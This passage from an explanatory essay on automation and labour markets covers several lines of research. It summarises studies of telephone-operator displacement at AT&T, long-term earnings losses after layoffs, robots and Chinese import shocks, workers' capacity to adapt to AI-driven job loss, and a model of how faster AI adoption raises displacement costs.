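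Young women's overall employment did not fall. The estimated effect on the share in work was +0.03 percentage points, from a base of 40 percent, with no detectable change in how many were at school or married. The share of young women's jobs in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.52 points, and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points. Together, these gains offset nearly nine-tenths of the loss of operator jobs. Women aged 21 to 25 often moved into office work, where pay was similar. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to become waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they worked in fell by about 2 percent.

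The finding of no employment loss is imprecise. Operators had made up 0.66 percent of all young women in these cities, and the margin of error on the employment estimate is about 0.8 percentage points either way. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they can reject a loss as large as the original shock only at just above the 10 percent significance level, which falls short of the usual standard. The growth in typing and restaurant jobs makes a full loss unlikely. The effect on wages is even less certain. The economists found no clear fall, but the census did not collect data on pay until 1940, and their estimates could miss a change of 10 percent in either direction.

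The reason the other jobs appeared is also unclear. Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain it, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. In the task model of Acemoglu and Restrepo, a machine that raises productivity so little should harm workers. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before, for example when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in an earlier version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, also found more newspaper advertisements for these occupations after a switch. This evidence is indirect and does not extend to restaurants,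 where they saw no comparable spread into new industries.

In cities where the Depression was most severe, employment of young women fell after the telephone exchange was automated, and it fell further where the local slump was worse. Young women also fared worse in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly hired men. Automation therefore caused a measurable loss of employment only where other employers were not hiring.

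### Women who already worked as operators

Following the existing operators was harder, because most women changed their surname when they married and so could not be traced by the usual methods of matching census records. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach census entries to their ancestors. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. For about three-quarters of the operators, they also found working women of similar age, background and family situation in the same neighbourhood. This comparison let them account for the many women who stopped working as they grew older, whatever AT&T did.

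Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to machines were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of a third, and about 4 points less likely to have any job. The effects were largest for women who had been 26 or older at the start, who were 12 to 14 points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. This means that more than half of the displaced older women ended up without work. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger operators.

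Operators who still had jobs were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The typical pay of their occupations was about 5.5 percent lower than it would have been without the switch. Few found another switchboard job, although hotels, hospitals and large firms were hiring operators. Some moved away, which is striking because few people then expected women to have long careers.

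These figures probably understate the harm. Typical pay in an occupation does not show whether a former operator started again at the bottom of it, and a census every ten years misses months without work in between. A government survey from 1933 found that of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and earned less afterwards.

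The contrast between young entrants and incumbent operators is the study's most important result for the AI debate. Most of the jobs that disappeared would have gone to young entrants, because the company kept its experienced women for the more difficult calls that remained. Young white American-born women made up more than two-thirds of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 and little more than a quarter in 1940. Yet the lasting losses fell on incumbents, because a woman of 35 had spent years acquiring a skill that one company no longer needed, whereas a girl of 15 could learn to type instead. Weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is therefore a sign of automation, but it does not show whether those young people will end up out of work.

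### Why automating one job took AT&T so long

The change from manual to dial service was sudden in each city but extremely slow across the country. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and retired its last manual exchange in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why the change took so long, given that AT&T had money, engineers and its own equipment factory.

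AT&T was slow to replace its operators partly because early machines were no cheaper or better. It had also built its whole business around the women at the switchboard, who timed calls, wrote the tickets from which the company prepared bills, and helped callers who did not know a number. Telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers could say to an operator but could not dial until AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial. The company also had to supply new telephones and directories, rewire buildings, retrain staff, persuade regulators to approve new charges and teach the public to dial.

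The economists illustrate the difficulty with a small model. A firm carries out several activities, each combining its own task with one central task, such as connecting calls. Doing both tasks by hand costs 1 − *β*, where *β* is the saving from using matching methods. If the firm automates only the central task, it saves *α*/2 but loses the match, so the cost becomes 1 − *α*/2. If it automates both, the cost is 1 − *α* − *β*. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.15, the three costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Replacing only the operator makes the firm worse off, even though the machine does her task more cheaply. Automating everything is worthwhile if the saving covers the investment in new equipment for every activity. Firms in this position may automate nothing for years and then automate many tasks at once.

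That accounts for the first thirty years, but the remaining sixty had more to do with the size of towns. A network with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 2 million for 2,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in big cities, and AT&T's planners feared that they would eventually have to hire most of the young women living there. In a small town, a few operators could easily handle the calls, so a machine saved little. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to machines, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller places.

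AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that it lacked the incentive to automate quickly, because regulators let it raise charges to cover new equipment. Automation was just as slow in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991), where the state ran the telephones. AT&T's history shows that a machine able to do a job may take decades to replace most of the people who do it. But one company's history cannot establish how fast AI will spread, and software is easier to distribute than switching equipment.

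Growth in telephone use also hid much of the displacement. Women in one city after another lost their jobs as operators, yet the total number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930. By then, nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials. The number of operators fell to 153,000 by 1940.

### Why weavers and operators fared differently

The harm to workers seems to depend less on how quickly a new technology arrives than on how fast jobs disappear compared with how fast people leave them anyway. Power looms spread over several decades and handloom weavers still suffered badly, whereas most young operators found other work after a city's telephone exchange switched to dial in minutes. Suppose an exchange has 100 operators, 40 percent of those remaining leave each year, and the dial system will need only 20. If the company announces the change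 three years ahead and hires only temporary staff from then on, about 22 of the original operators are left when the switch comes, and it has to dismiss almost none of them. In reality, the women who left quickly were mostly young, so high turnover did much less to protect the few who had made a career of the job and stayed to the end.

AT&T could stop hiring operators, but nobody controlled who took up a loom, and people with few other prospects kept doing so as pay fell. This difference in control probably also explains why the harm took different forms. Weavers were paid by the piece, so when work was short or cloth prices fell, they all earned less, but few lost their work outright. AT&T set wages and decided how many operators it needed, so it adjusted by employing fewer of them.

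The alternatives were different too. American offices were expanding in the 1920s and needed literate young women like those AT&T had been hiring, though many employers refused to hire Black or married women. The weaver's nearest alternative was factory work, but factory owners preferred to hire his children. Even for young women entering the workforce, finding other work depended on the dial telephone replacing only one kind of job. Feigenbaum and Gross note that it directly affected a small share of total employment compared with the technologies people worry about now. If AI takes over clerical work and customer service at the same time, young people shut out of one cannot count on finding work in the other.

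A modern unemployment rate would not have clearly shown either group's losses, because the weavers mostly lost pay and many of the older operators who lost their jobs left the labour force.

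## What displaced workers and their regions lose

Modern earnings records let economists follow people every year for two decades after an employer cuts their jobs, whereas the census is taken only every ten years. Workers who had been in a job for several years lose a great deal, even when unemployment is low and they soon find other work. Their losses can last long after the economy has adjusted.

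### How economists measure the loss

The pay a worker loses from a layoff should be measured against what she would have earned had she kept her job, because her pay would have changed anyway. Suppose an office manager earned $50,000 when her employer closed the branch, and earns $46,000 five years later. Over the same period, the pay of similar women who kept their jobs rose from $50,000 to $55,000. Her pay has fallen by $4,000, but she earns $9,000 a year less than she probably would have, which is 18 percent of her old pay.

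Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, made this kind of comparison with US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They concentrated on men aged 50 or younger who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. They counted a man as displaced if he left in a year when his employer, with at least 50 staff, was making a lasting cut of 30 percent or more in its workforce. The comparison group was similar men who stayed with their employers that year and the next two. In simplified form, their statistical model splits a man's earnings in any year into

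earnings = his own usual level + effect of the calendar year + effect of his age + effect of having lost his job *k* years ago,

and the last term is the loss.

Employers may lay off their weakest workers, who would have fallen behind anyway. The first term removes differences between men that stay the same over time. To address differences that change, von Wachter and two co-authors had earlier compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at other firms, and found very similar losses. The comparison group matters more. If it also includes men who quit or who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs, the estimated loss falls by about a quarter.

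### Losing a job in a slump

Much of this research follows *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. Those who left struggling firms earned on average 25 percent a year less in the long term than they otherwise would have. Their earnings began to fall before they left, and the size of the loss depended more on the local job market and their old industry than on their age or sex.

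Pennsylvania was an unusually bad place to lose a job in those years. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the analysis for Connecticut in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* and found an initial earnings loss of more than 30 percent, which shrank to 15 percent or less after six years. In both states, the losses fell mainly on people who claimed unemployment benefits, and Pennsylvania had an exceptionally high share of claimants.

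Using the national records, Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less in the first year, and still about 10 percent less ten to twenty years later. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less in the first year and 15 to 20 percent less in the second decade. The table below applies these losses to a man who earned $50,000 and adds them up over twenty years, with later losses discounted at 5 percent a year.

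| US unemployment rate when the job ended | Loss in years of former pay | Loss on former pay of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | $103,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

A loss of $78,000 is equivalent to losing about $6,000 a year for twenty years, and a loss of $141,000 to losing nearly $10,800 a year. These figures leave out taxes and benefits, but benefits replace only a modest part of the loss, even in Germany, where unemployment insurance is generous.

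Davis and von Wachter found that a weak job market mostly affects how far pay falls at first, and that pay then recovers at roughly the same pace as in good times. One explanation for the lost pay is that people who lose their jobs have to start again in lower-paid work and move up from there. But when the two economists tested a model of this kind, it produced less than a quarter of the actual loss, and the losses it predicted hardly changed with the state of the economy. Severe recessions also destroy more of the jobs that long-serving workers hold, so the people laid off in 1982 may have had more to lose than those laid off in 1998.

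Whatever the cause, these results support the view that strong demand helps displaced workers a lot. But a man who lost his job when unemployment was below 5 percent still lost about a year's pay. If each of the 15 million people whom Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace lost $78,000, the total would be nearly $1.2 trillion. That estimate is too high, because many of them will not have been in their jobs for long. Davis and von Wachter estimate that American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011. Many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little hardship.

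### Why pay stays low

Most displaced workers find another job, so long-term unemployment cannot explain most of their lost earnings. *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses* (2020), a study of people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession, traces the loss mainly to hourly pay, which drops at once and recovers slowly, if at all. Only 11 percent of the lost earnings came from losing an employer that paid everyone more than the going rate. The rest suggests that workers had skills that were valuable only in the old job, or had been a particularly good fit with their employer.

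Technology makes those skills lose value faster. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in nearly all American online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. On that estimate, if a bookkeeper earns 20 percent less after losing her job, 9 of the 20 points are due to changes in what employers want. Her employer may have closed for reasons unrelated to technology, but new bookkeeping jobs require software she has never used, so she takes lower-paid work that needs only the skills she has.

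AI could make job loss more expensive even for people who lose their jobs for other reasons. While they stay with their employer, they can learn new tools gradually or do without them, but once they are looking for work, they have to meet the requirements of newly advertised jobs.

### When a whole occupation shrinks

Studies of shrinking occupations find much smaller losses. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985. They used American occupational handbooks to identify occupations that later lost at least a quarter of their jobs, mostly because of technology, and compared people who worked in those occupations in 1985 with similar people who did not. The men in the two groups had scored about equally well on military tests of cognitive ability, after adjusting for age,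 schooling and other factors. By 2013, the people from declining occupations had earned 2 to 5 percent less in total and had worked 1 to 2 percent fewer years.

This is consistent with the American layoff studies, because Edin and colleagues averaged over everyone in a declining occupation, including the many who never lost a job. Workers in Davis and von Wachter's study lost about 12 percent of their future earnings on average after losing their jobs. If a third of the people in an occupation had losses of that size and the others lost nothing, the average loss across the occupation would be 4 percent. Most of the Swedish decline was also gradual, so employers could shrink through retirement and by hiring less, and workers could change jobs without becoming unemployed. But a mass layoff puts many people with similar skills on the same local job market at once.

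Studies of the United States and Norway found similar results, which suggests that Sweden's strong unions and public retraining programmes do not explain its low figure. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 2.4 million Americans from 2000 to 2020. People who began in an occupation that shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5 percent less in total, although they worked slightly more. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in Norway* (Barth, Hoen and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of 4.7 percent. In the American study, the children of these households were much less tied to declining occupations than their parents, as farmers' children had been.

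In Sweden, the lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost more than the average, at 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. Edin and colleagues point out that simple economic theory predicts the opposite. If typing jobs disappear and typists can freely become cashiers, the best typists have the most to lose, because they may not be equally good cashiers. The prediction fails because changing occupation takes time and money, and people who were struggling in their old occupation probably take longest to find a new one. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time lost across the declining occupations, and retraining courses for just under a tenth.

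How much workers lose depends on their specialisation as well as their ability. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, measured how much better off Swedish workers were in their own occupation than in their best alternative. Generalists, for whom the gap was small, tended to leave routine work, and their pay then grew about as fast as that of similar people who had never done it. Most specialists stayed, and their pay grew more slowly.

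### Health, family and age

Losing a stable job can also shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the earnings histories of men in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s with national death records up to 2006. In the first years after a mass layoff, death rates among long-serving men rose by up to 100 percent, though for middle-aged men the yearly risk had been small. The risk then fell but stayed above that of comparable men for the whole twenty years. If it never returns to normal, these men would live 1 to 1.5 years less. Davis and von Wachter call Pennsylvania in the early 1980s a very bad case and expect smaller effects in most other times and places. Researchers have nevertheless found higher mortality after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where health care does not depend on having a job. Other studies find that children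 do worse at school when their parents lose their jobs, and that sons earn less when their fathers' earnings fall permanently.

Which age group loses most depends on the measure. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men in their fifties lost 24 percent of what they would otherwise have earned over the next ten years, while men in their thirties lost 8 percent over twenty. Measured in years of former pay, men in their twenties whose jobs ended in a recession lost the most, four years' worth, because their pay was still low and would have risen quickly. They had decades to recover, whereas men in their fifties might have no time before they retired. Women lost 1.5 years of former pay and men 1.7.

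### Robots in American and German factories

Layoffs also harm people who keep their jobs, because displaced workers spend less in local shops and compete for the remaining jobs. Economists measure the total effect by comparing places. For the United States, they use commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work.

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared American commuting zones by their exposure to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. A zone with many car factories was more exposed than one with many food factories, because carmakers bought far more robots. To exclude robots that American firms bought for local reasons, they predicted each zone's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points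 and wages by 0.42 percent. The number of robots rose by about one per thousand workers in those years, so the national loss was only a few hundred thousand jobs, but it fell heavily on a few industrial areas.

Germany had several times as many robots per worker as the United States, yet *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found no fall in total employment in the German regions that used the most robots. Manufacturing lost jobs, but new jobs in services made up for them. Workers already in the affected factories became more likely to stay with their employer, because firms moved them to new tasks, often in better occupations. The loss fell mainly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. More of them went to university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

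The same kind of machine therefore had different effects in two rich countries. German works councils and unions make layoffs expensive and negotiate over job security. German manufacturers were also expanding their exports, so they had other work for their staff. Neither study can establish how much each factor contributed, but the German case shows that firms can automate quickly without dismissing their existing staff.

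### Chinese imports and the towns that made the same goods

Imports can remove the demand for a town's work as suddenly as a new technology can. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that between 1990 and 2007, US areas whose factories made the goods that China was beginning to export had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people outside the labour force than other areas. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment in that period to Chinese imports. The effects were larger and more concentrated than many economists had expected before the 2000s, when they thought the effects would spread across the country as people moved.

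That paper's data ended in 2007 and followed places, whose residents change over time. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2019 and linked individual workers' records to identify who held the jobs. It measured each area's exposure by its mix of industries in 2000, and used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China's own rise. The table gives the estimated effect of being one standard deviation more exposed, a large but not unusual difference between areas.

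| Effect in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, as a share of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, on the same base | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, on the same base | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults in work | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, the exposed areas had lost about one in seven factory jobs. For the first ten years, growth in other jobs made up for only part of the loss, but it then became so fast that these areas ended up with more jobs than they would have had without the exposure. The share of adults in work stayed lower, although the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number of jobs could rise while the share in work fell because the population grew. For example, if an area with 1,000 adults, 700 of them in work, gains 21 jobs and 45 adults, employment rises to 721 but the share in work falls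 from 70 percent to 69.

The new jobs went mainly to young people who had been below working age in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job. Many were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and most of the growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. People who had worked in factories in the more exposed areas in 2000 were about one percentage point less likely to have a job in 2010. By 2019 that gap had mostly closed, but they were 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing and 1.2 points less likely to have a local manufacturing job. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. The lowest-paid had more trouble staying in work, and those in the middle had less chance of moving up, even if they stayed in manufacturing.

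Exposed factory workers became 1.6 percentage points less likely to take a job in another area, although economists had expected people to move to where the jobs were. Autor and colleagues suggest, but cannot prove, that cheaper housing gave people a reason to stay. As former factory workers retired, their pensions and public health insurance brought in outside money that paid for nurses and care workers, so some of the town's recovery may have consisted of caring for the people who had lost the earlier jobs.

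This result complicates any claim that a region has adjusted. The number of jobs had recovered completely by 2019, but a 55-year-old former furniture maker in the region might not have recovered at all. In both the American and the German studies, factory employment also shrank largely because fewer young people took factory jobs, so much of the decline never appeared as layoffs.

The estimates compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they miss anything that affected all areas equally, such as lower prices for consumers. They also vary by country. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as they bought more from it, lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain. Japanese regions that imported a lot from China gained jobs.

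### How far these cases apply to AI

Factories cluster, and a town that made furniture might make little else, but office work is spread much more evenly. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates that the workers for whom losing a job to AI would be hardest make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of employment in each of 927 American urban areas, and between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine-tenths of them. Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be in places with dense job markets, where displaced workers do better. In Sweden, people in thinly populated areas lose considerably more after a layoff than otherwise similar people in cities.

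A local collapse like that of the furniture towns therefore seems less likely with AI. The possible exceptions are university towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, which have the highest shares of vulnerable workers because universities and government offices employ many clerks. In most cities, the studies of declining occupations are probably a better guide than the China shock. If so, the average loss would be around 5 percent of career earnings, with larger losses for workers who were already badly paid.

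Edin and colleagues give two reasons why future losses could be greater. The decline they studied was slow, and if machine learning improves quickly, occupations may shrink faster than people retire. The decline they studied also mostly spared highly skilled occupations. A lawyer who has spent ten years learning things useful only in law has more to lose than a machine operator who learned the job in months. But the evidence on education is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which graduates' wages fell by 20 percent after job loss and those of high-school dropouts by 3 percent, and another in which more educated workers had smaller losses.

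Living in a large city protects displaced workers only if other employers there are hiring. San Jose made a lot of computer hardware and was heavily exposed to Chinese imports, but its well-paid jobs outside manufacturing grew so fast that Autor and colleagues excluded it from their analysis as an outlier. Many of those jobs were in software and other professional work, and AI can now do much of that work. If demand for programmers, analysts and designers fell at the same time, San Jose would lose the alternatives that protected it when Chinese imports grew.

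AI that helps workers could also harm some of them. Manning and Aguirre review a study of technologies that augment labour, which found almost no effect on young workers' earnings but a significant loss for older workers. The two effects differed by 1.7 percentage points. An experienced worker's knowledge of the old method loses value when a new tool makes the job easier to learn. Someone may therefore keep a job in a growing occupation and still earn less because of AI.

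### Who has the least capacity to adapt

Measures of AI exposure estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, not how well its workers would cope with losing the job. Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 occupations, covering about 96 percent of the US workforce. It averages four measures with equal weight: the typical worker's savings, the share of workers aged 55 or over, the density of the job markets where its workers live, and how transferable their skills are. An occupation that scores 14 has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of American workers do.

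Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as marketing management and financial analysis. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, combine high exposure with a capacity score in the bottom quarter. About 5 million of them are general office clerks (with a score of 22), secretaries and administrative assistants (14) or medical secretaries (23). Women make up 86 percent of the 6.1 million (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). Unlike most of the telephone operators, many of these workers are well past the age at which it is easy to start again in another occupation.

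The index describes the average worker in an occupation, which can hide large differences between a secretary with savings and a degree and a colleague with neither. It also combines protection from hardship with the ability to find good work. Savings are the component most closely linked to AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills. A financial analyst with savings can pay the mortgage while looking for a job, but there is little evidence that savings lead to better pay in the next one. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer without noticeably raising their new wages. The figure of 26.5 million is therefore better evidence that workers can cover rent and food than that their careers will recover. The baseline index also treats only older workers as less adaptable, although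 young workers' losses can be large over a whole career.

The measure of transferable skills has a more serious weakness if AI spreads quickly. For occupation *i*, it averages the similarity between its skills and those of every other occupation *j*, giving more weight to occupations that are large and expected to grow:

transferability of *i* = Σ (jobs in *j* × similarity of *i* and *j* × (1 + expected growth of *j*)) ÷ Σ (jobs in *j* × (1 + expected growth of *j*)).

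Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations of equal size. One is very similar to her own (0.9), and official forecasts expect it to shrink by 10 percent over ten years. The other is less similar (0.5), and they expect it to grow by 10 percent. Her score is 0.68. If AI instead halved the first occupation, her score would fall only to about 0.63, although half of the jobs she could most easily do would be gone. Web designers have the highest score of all highly exposed occupations, but several of the jobs most similar to theirs, such as web developer and software tester, are also highly exposed.

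Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that past patterns of job loss may not hold if AI changes the whole economy. They give the example of childcare, which has little exposure to AI. If many displaced clerks looked for work there, both they and existing childcare workers could find it harder to earn a living.

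## Why faster adoption makes the same automation cost more

If many displaced clerks look for childcare work in the same year, they will have a harder time than if they arrive over ten years. The speed of automation could therefore matter as much to workers as its final extent. Several recent economic models estimate how much the same automation costs at different speeds.

### The same automation in fifteen years or in four

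To study the effect of speed alone, economists hold the total amount of automation fixed and vary only its timing. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 percent of the work people do now, and that a tenth of this change has already happened. The rest would displace 31.5 percent of the workforce, however quickly it came.

He assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that describes the spread of many technologies. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows down again as few firms are left to convert. If *a* is the fraction of eventual adoption reached so far and *κ* is the speed, then

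adoption per year = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

workers displaced per year = 0.35 × *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

The product *a* × (1 − *a*) reaches its maximum of one quarter when *a* is one half, so displacement peaks at 0.35 × *κ* ÷ 4 of the workforce per year. The two paths below differ only in *κ*.

| | Slower path (*κ* = 0.3) | Faster path (*κ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 percent adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
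| Time until displacement peaks | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Total displaced, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |

Both paths are severe. Even the slower one displaces 28 percent of the workforce in under fifteen years, or about 1.9 percent a year, which is twice the rate Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects. The 35 percent figure comes from a scenario, not a forecast.

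### A queue for new work

Moving people into a different kind of work takes teachers, training places, licences, careers advice and sometimes help with moving house. Governments and firms can provide more of these, but only gradually. Levy Yeyati represents them all with a single number, *Z*, the largest number of workers the economy can move into new jobs in a year. If *U* workers are waiting or retraining, then

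moves completed per year = *Z* × (1 − exp(−*rU* ÷ *Z*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *r* is the rate at which people finish when there is no congestion. He sets *r* at 1.26 a year, which means an average of about nine and a half months. This figure comes from the records of a US federal programme that trains laid-off workers, and it counts people who finished their training and had a job two quarters after leaving the programme.

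In his central scenario, *Z* is 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, the same as peak displacement on the slower path. The formula then gives these results.

| People in the queue, share of workforce | Moves completed per year, share of workforce | Average wait if the queue stays this long |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Adding people to a short queue means more people finish, but once the queue is long, the system is almost at its limit and adding people mostly makes everyone wait longer.

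### When workers stop waiting

Displaced workers in this model can also leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. When an opportunity to leave occasionally arises, the worker compares the value of taking it, including the value of her free time, with the value of waiting for a new job.

Suppose a new job would be worth $300,000 to a laid-off bookkeeper over the rest of her career. If she expects to wait a year for it, and discounts the future at 4 percent a year as Levy Yeyati assumes, it is worth about $288,000 to her today. If she expects to wait 3.8 years, it is worth about $260,000. She would therefore turn down an early pension that she values at $270,000 if she expected to wait one year, but accept it if she expected to wait 3.8. Faster automation also makes retrained workers enter the remaining occupations at around the same time, which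 pushes down pay there and makes waiting even less attractive.

For the same amount of automation, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent on the slower path to 26 percent on the faster one. As a share of the whole workforce, this is an increase from about 2.5 percent to 8.2 percent. If *Z* is half as large, 24 percent of displaced workers leave on the slower path and 45 percent on the faster one.

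Levy Yeyati took the 8 percent input from a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. The survey covered people only once, so it cannot show how many of those outside the labour force would stay there. To estimate how strongly people react to worse prospects, he used a study of the long-term unemployed in 2007–11, about 9.3 percent of whom stopped looking for work each month. Ten more weeks of unemployment benefit lowered that figure by half a percentage point. He assumed that a quarter of this effect was lasting. The jump to 26 percent therefore depends on a small reaction to a modest change in benefits, which he applied to a much larger shock.

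Nobody in the model leaves the workforce for lack of demand for human labour. Employers in the rest of the economy keep hiring throughout, although at lower pay when many people arrive at once. The speed of the transition alone could therefore cause a large, lasting fall in the share of people at work, and people could easily mistake that fall for evidence that AI had made workers unnecessary.

The faster path would also cause very high joblessness for a time. After 4.4 years, it would have displaced 28 percent of the workforce, while at most 11.5 percent of the workforce could have moved into new jobs. Even if everyone who will ever give up on finding work had already done so, about 8 percent of the workforce would still be waiting for a job, on top of ordinary unemployment. The official unemployment rate would not count many of those in retraining.

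### What would make the faster path worthwhile

Faster adoption also brings the higher productivity about six years earlier on average. In Levy Yeyati's central scenario, the final productivity gain would have to be 12 percent for this benefit to offset the extra losses to workers, if only market output counts. About two-thirds of that 12 percent offsets the lost work of people who leave the labour force, and the rest offsets time spent in the queue.

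If the aim is to maximise welfare, the threshold is 7.2 percent, because people who stop working gain free time. This result is based on valuing free time at 58 percent of lost pay, an estimate from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of wages and hours. The applicants were looking for work, so they may have valued free time differently from a 50-year-old who has given up hope of a job. If free time is valued at 30 percent of lost pay, the welfare threshold rises to 9.5 percent.

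The thresholds also depend on how many workers the economy can move.

| Capacity *Z*, share of workforce per year | Gain needed to raise welfare | Gain needed to raise output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again in the last row because so many people leave the labour force on the slower path that faster adoption does less additional damage.

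Levy Yeyati compares these figures with low and high estimates by OECD researchers of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth, which compound to 4.1 and 9.4 percent over ten years. With the high estimate, the faster path raises welfare at every capacity in the table but raises output only at the highest. With the low estimate, it raises welfare only at the highest capacity and never raises output. A third estimate, of 1.4 percent, is based on the working time that people report saving with AI. With that estimate, the faster path raises neither welfare nor output at any capacity.

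This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the OECD researchers did not assume that AI would take over 35 percent of all work, and a technology that did so would probably raise productivity by more than they expected. In the model, workers receive 60 percent of national income, so the work of the 31.5 percent who are displaced costs about 19 percent of output. By a rough calculation, AI would have to do that work 38 percent more cheaply than people to raise output by 7.2 percent, and 63 percent more cheaply to raise it by 12 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that industrial robots saved about 30 percent, which is too little for either gain. Software that costs a tenth as much as a clerk would save 90 percent, more than enough for both. Rapid adoption, like automation in general, is most harmful when the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

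The welfare threshold also depends heavily on the total amount of automation. For the same acceleration, it drops to 3.8 percent if AI eventually takes over 25 percent of work, and is 9.9 percent if AI takes over 45 percent.

The weakest assumption is *Z*, which nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati names this gap as the main empirical limitation of his work. In a workforce the size of America's, 2.625 percent is about 4.4 million people a year. The federal programme behind the estimate of *r* trained only 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who change occupation never use it. American employers lay off far more than 4.4 million people even in an ordinary year, and many of them soon find work again. This suggests that the true capacity could be well above 4.4 million a year. But many of those people can return to the kind of job they lost, which is not possible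 for someone whose occupation AI has taken over.

### The cost to everyone else in the queue

An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to consider how long the queue is. Suppose 5 percent of the workforce is waiting, and an employer adds 100 people to the queue. Like the others, each of them completes a move at a rate of about 0.48 a year, so together they take nearly 48 places a year. But the total number of completed moves rises by only about 11 a year. The other 37 or so places would have gone to people who now wait longer.

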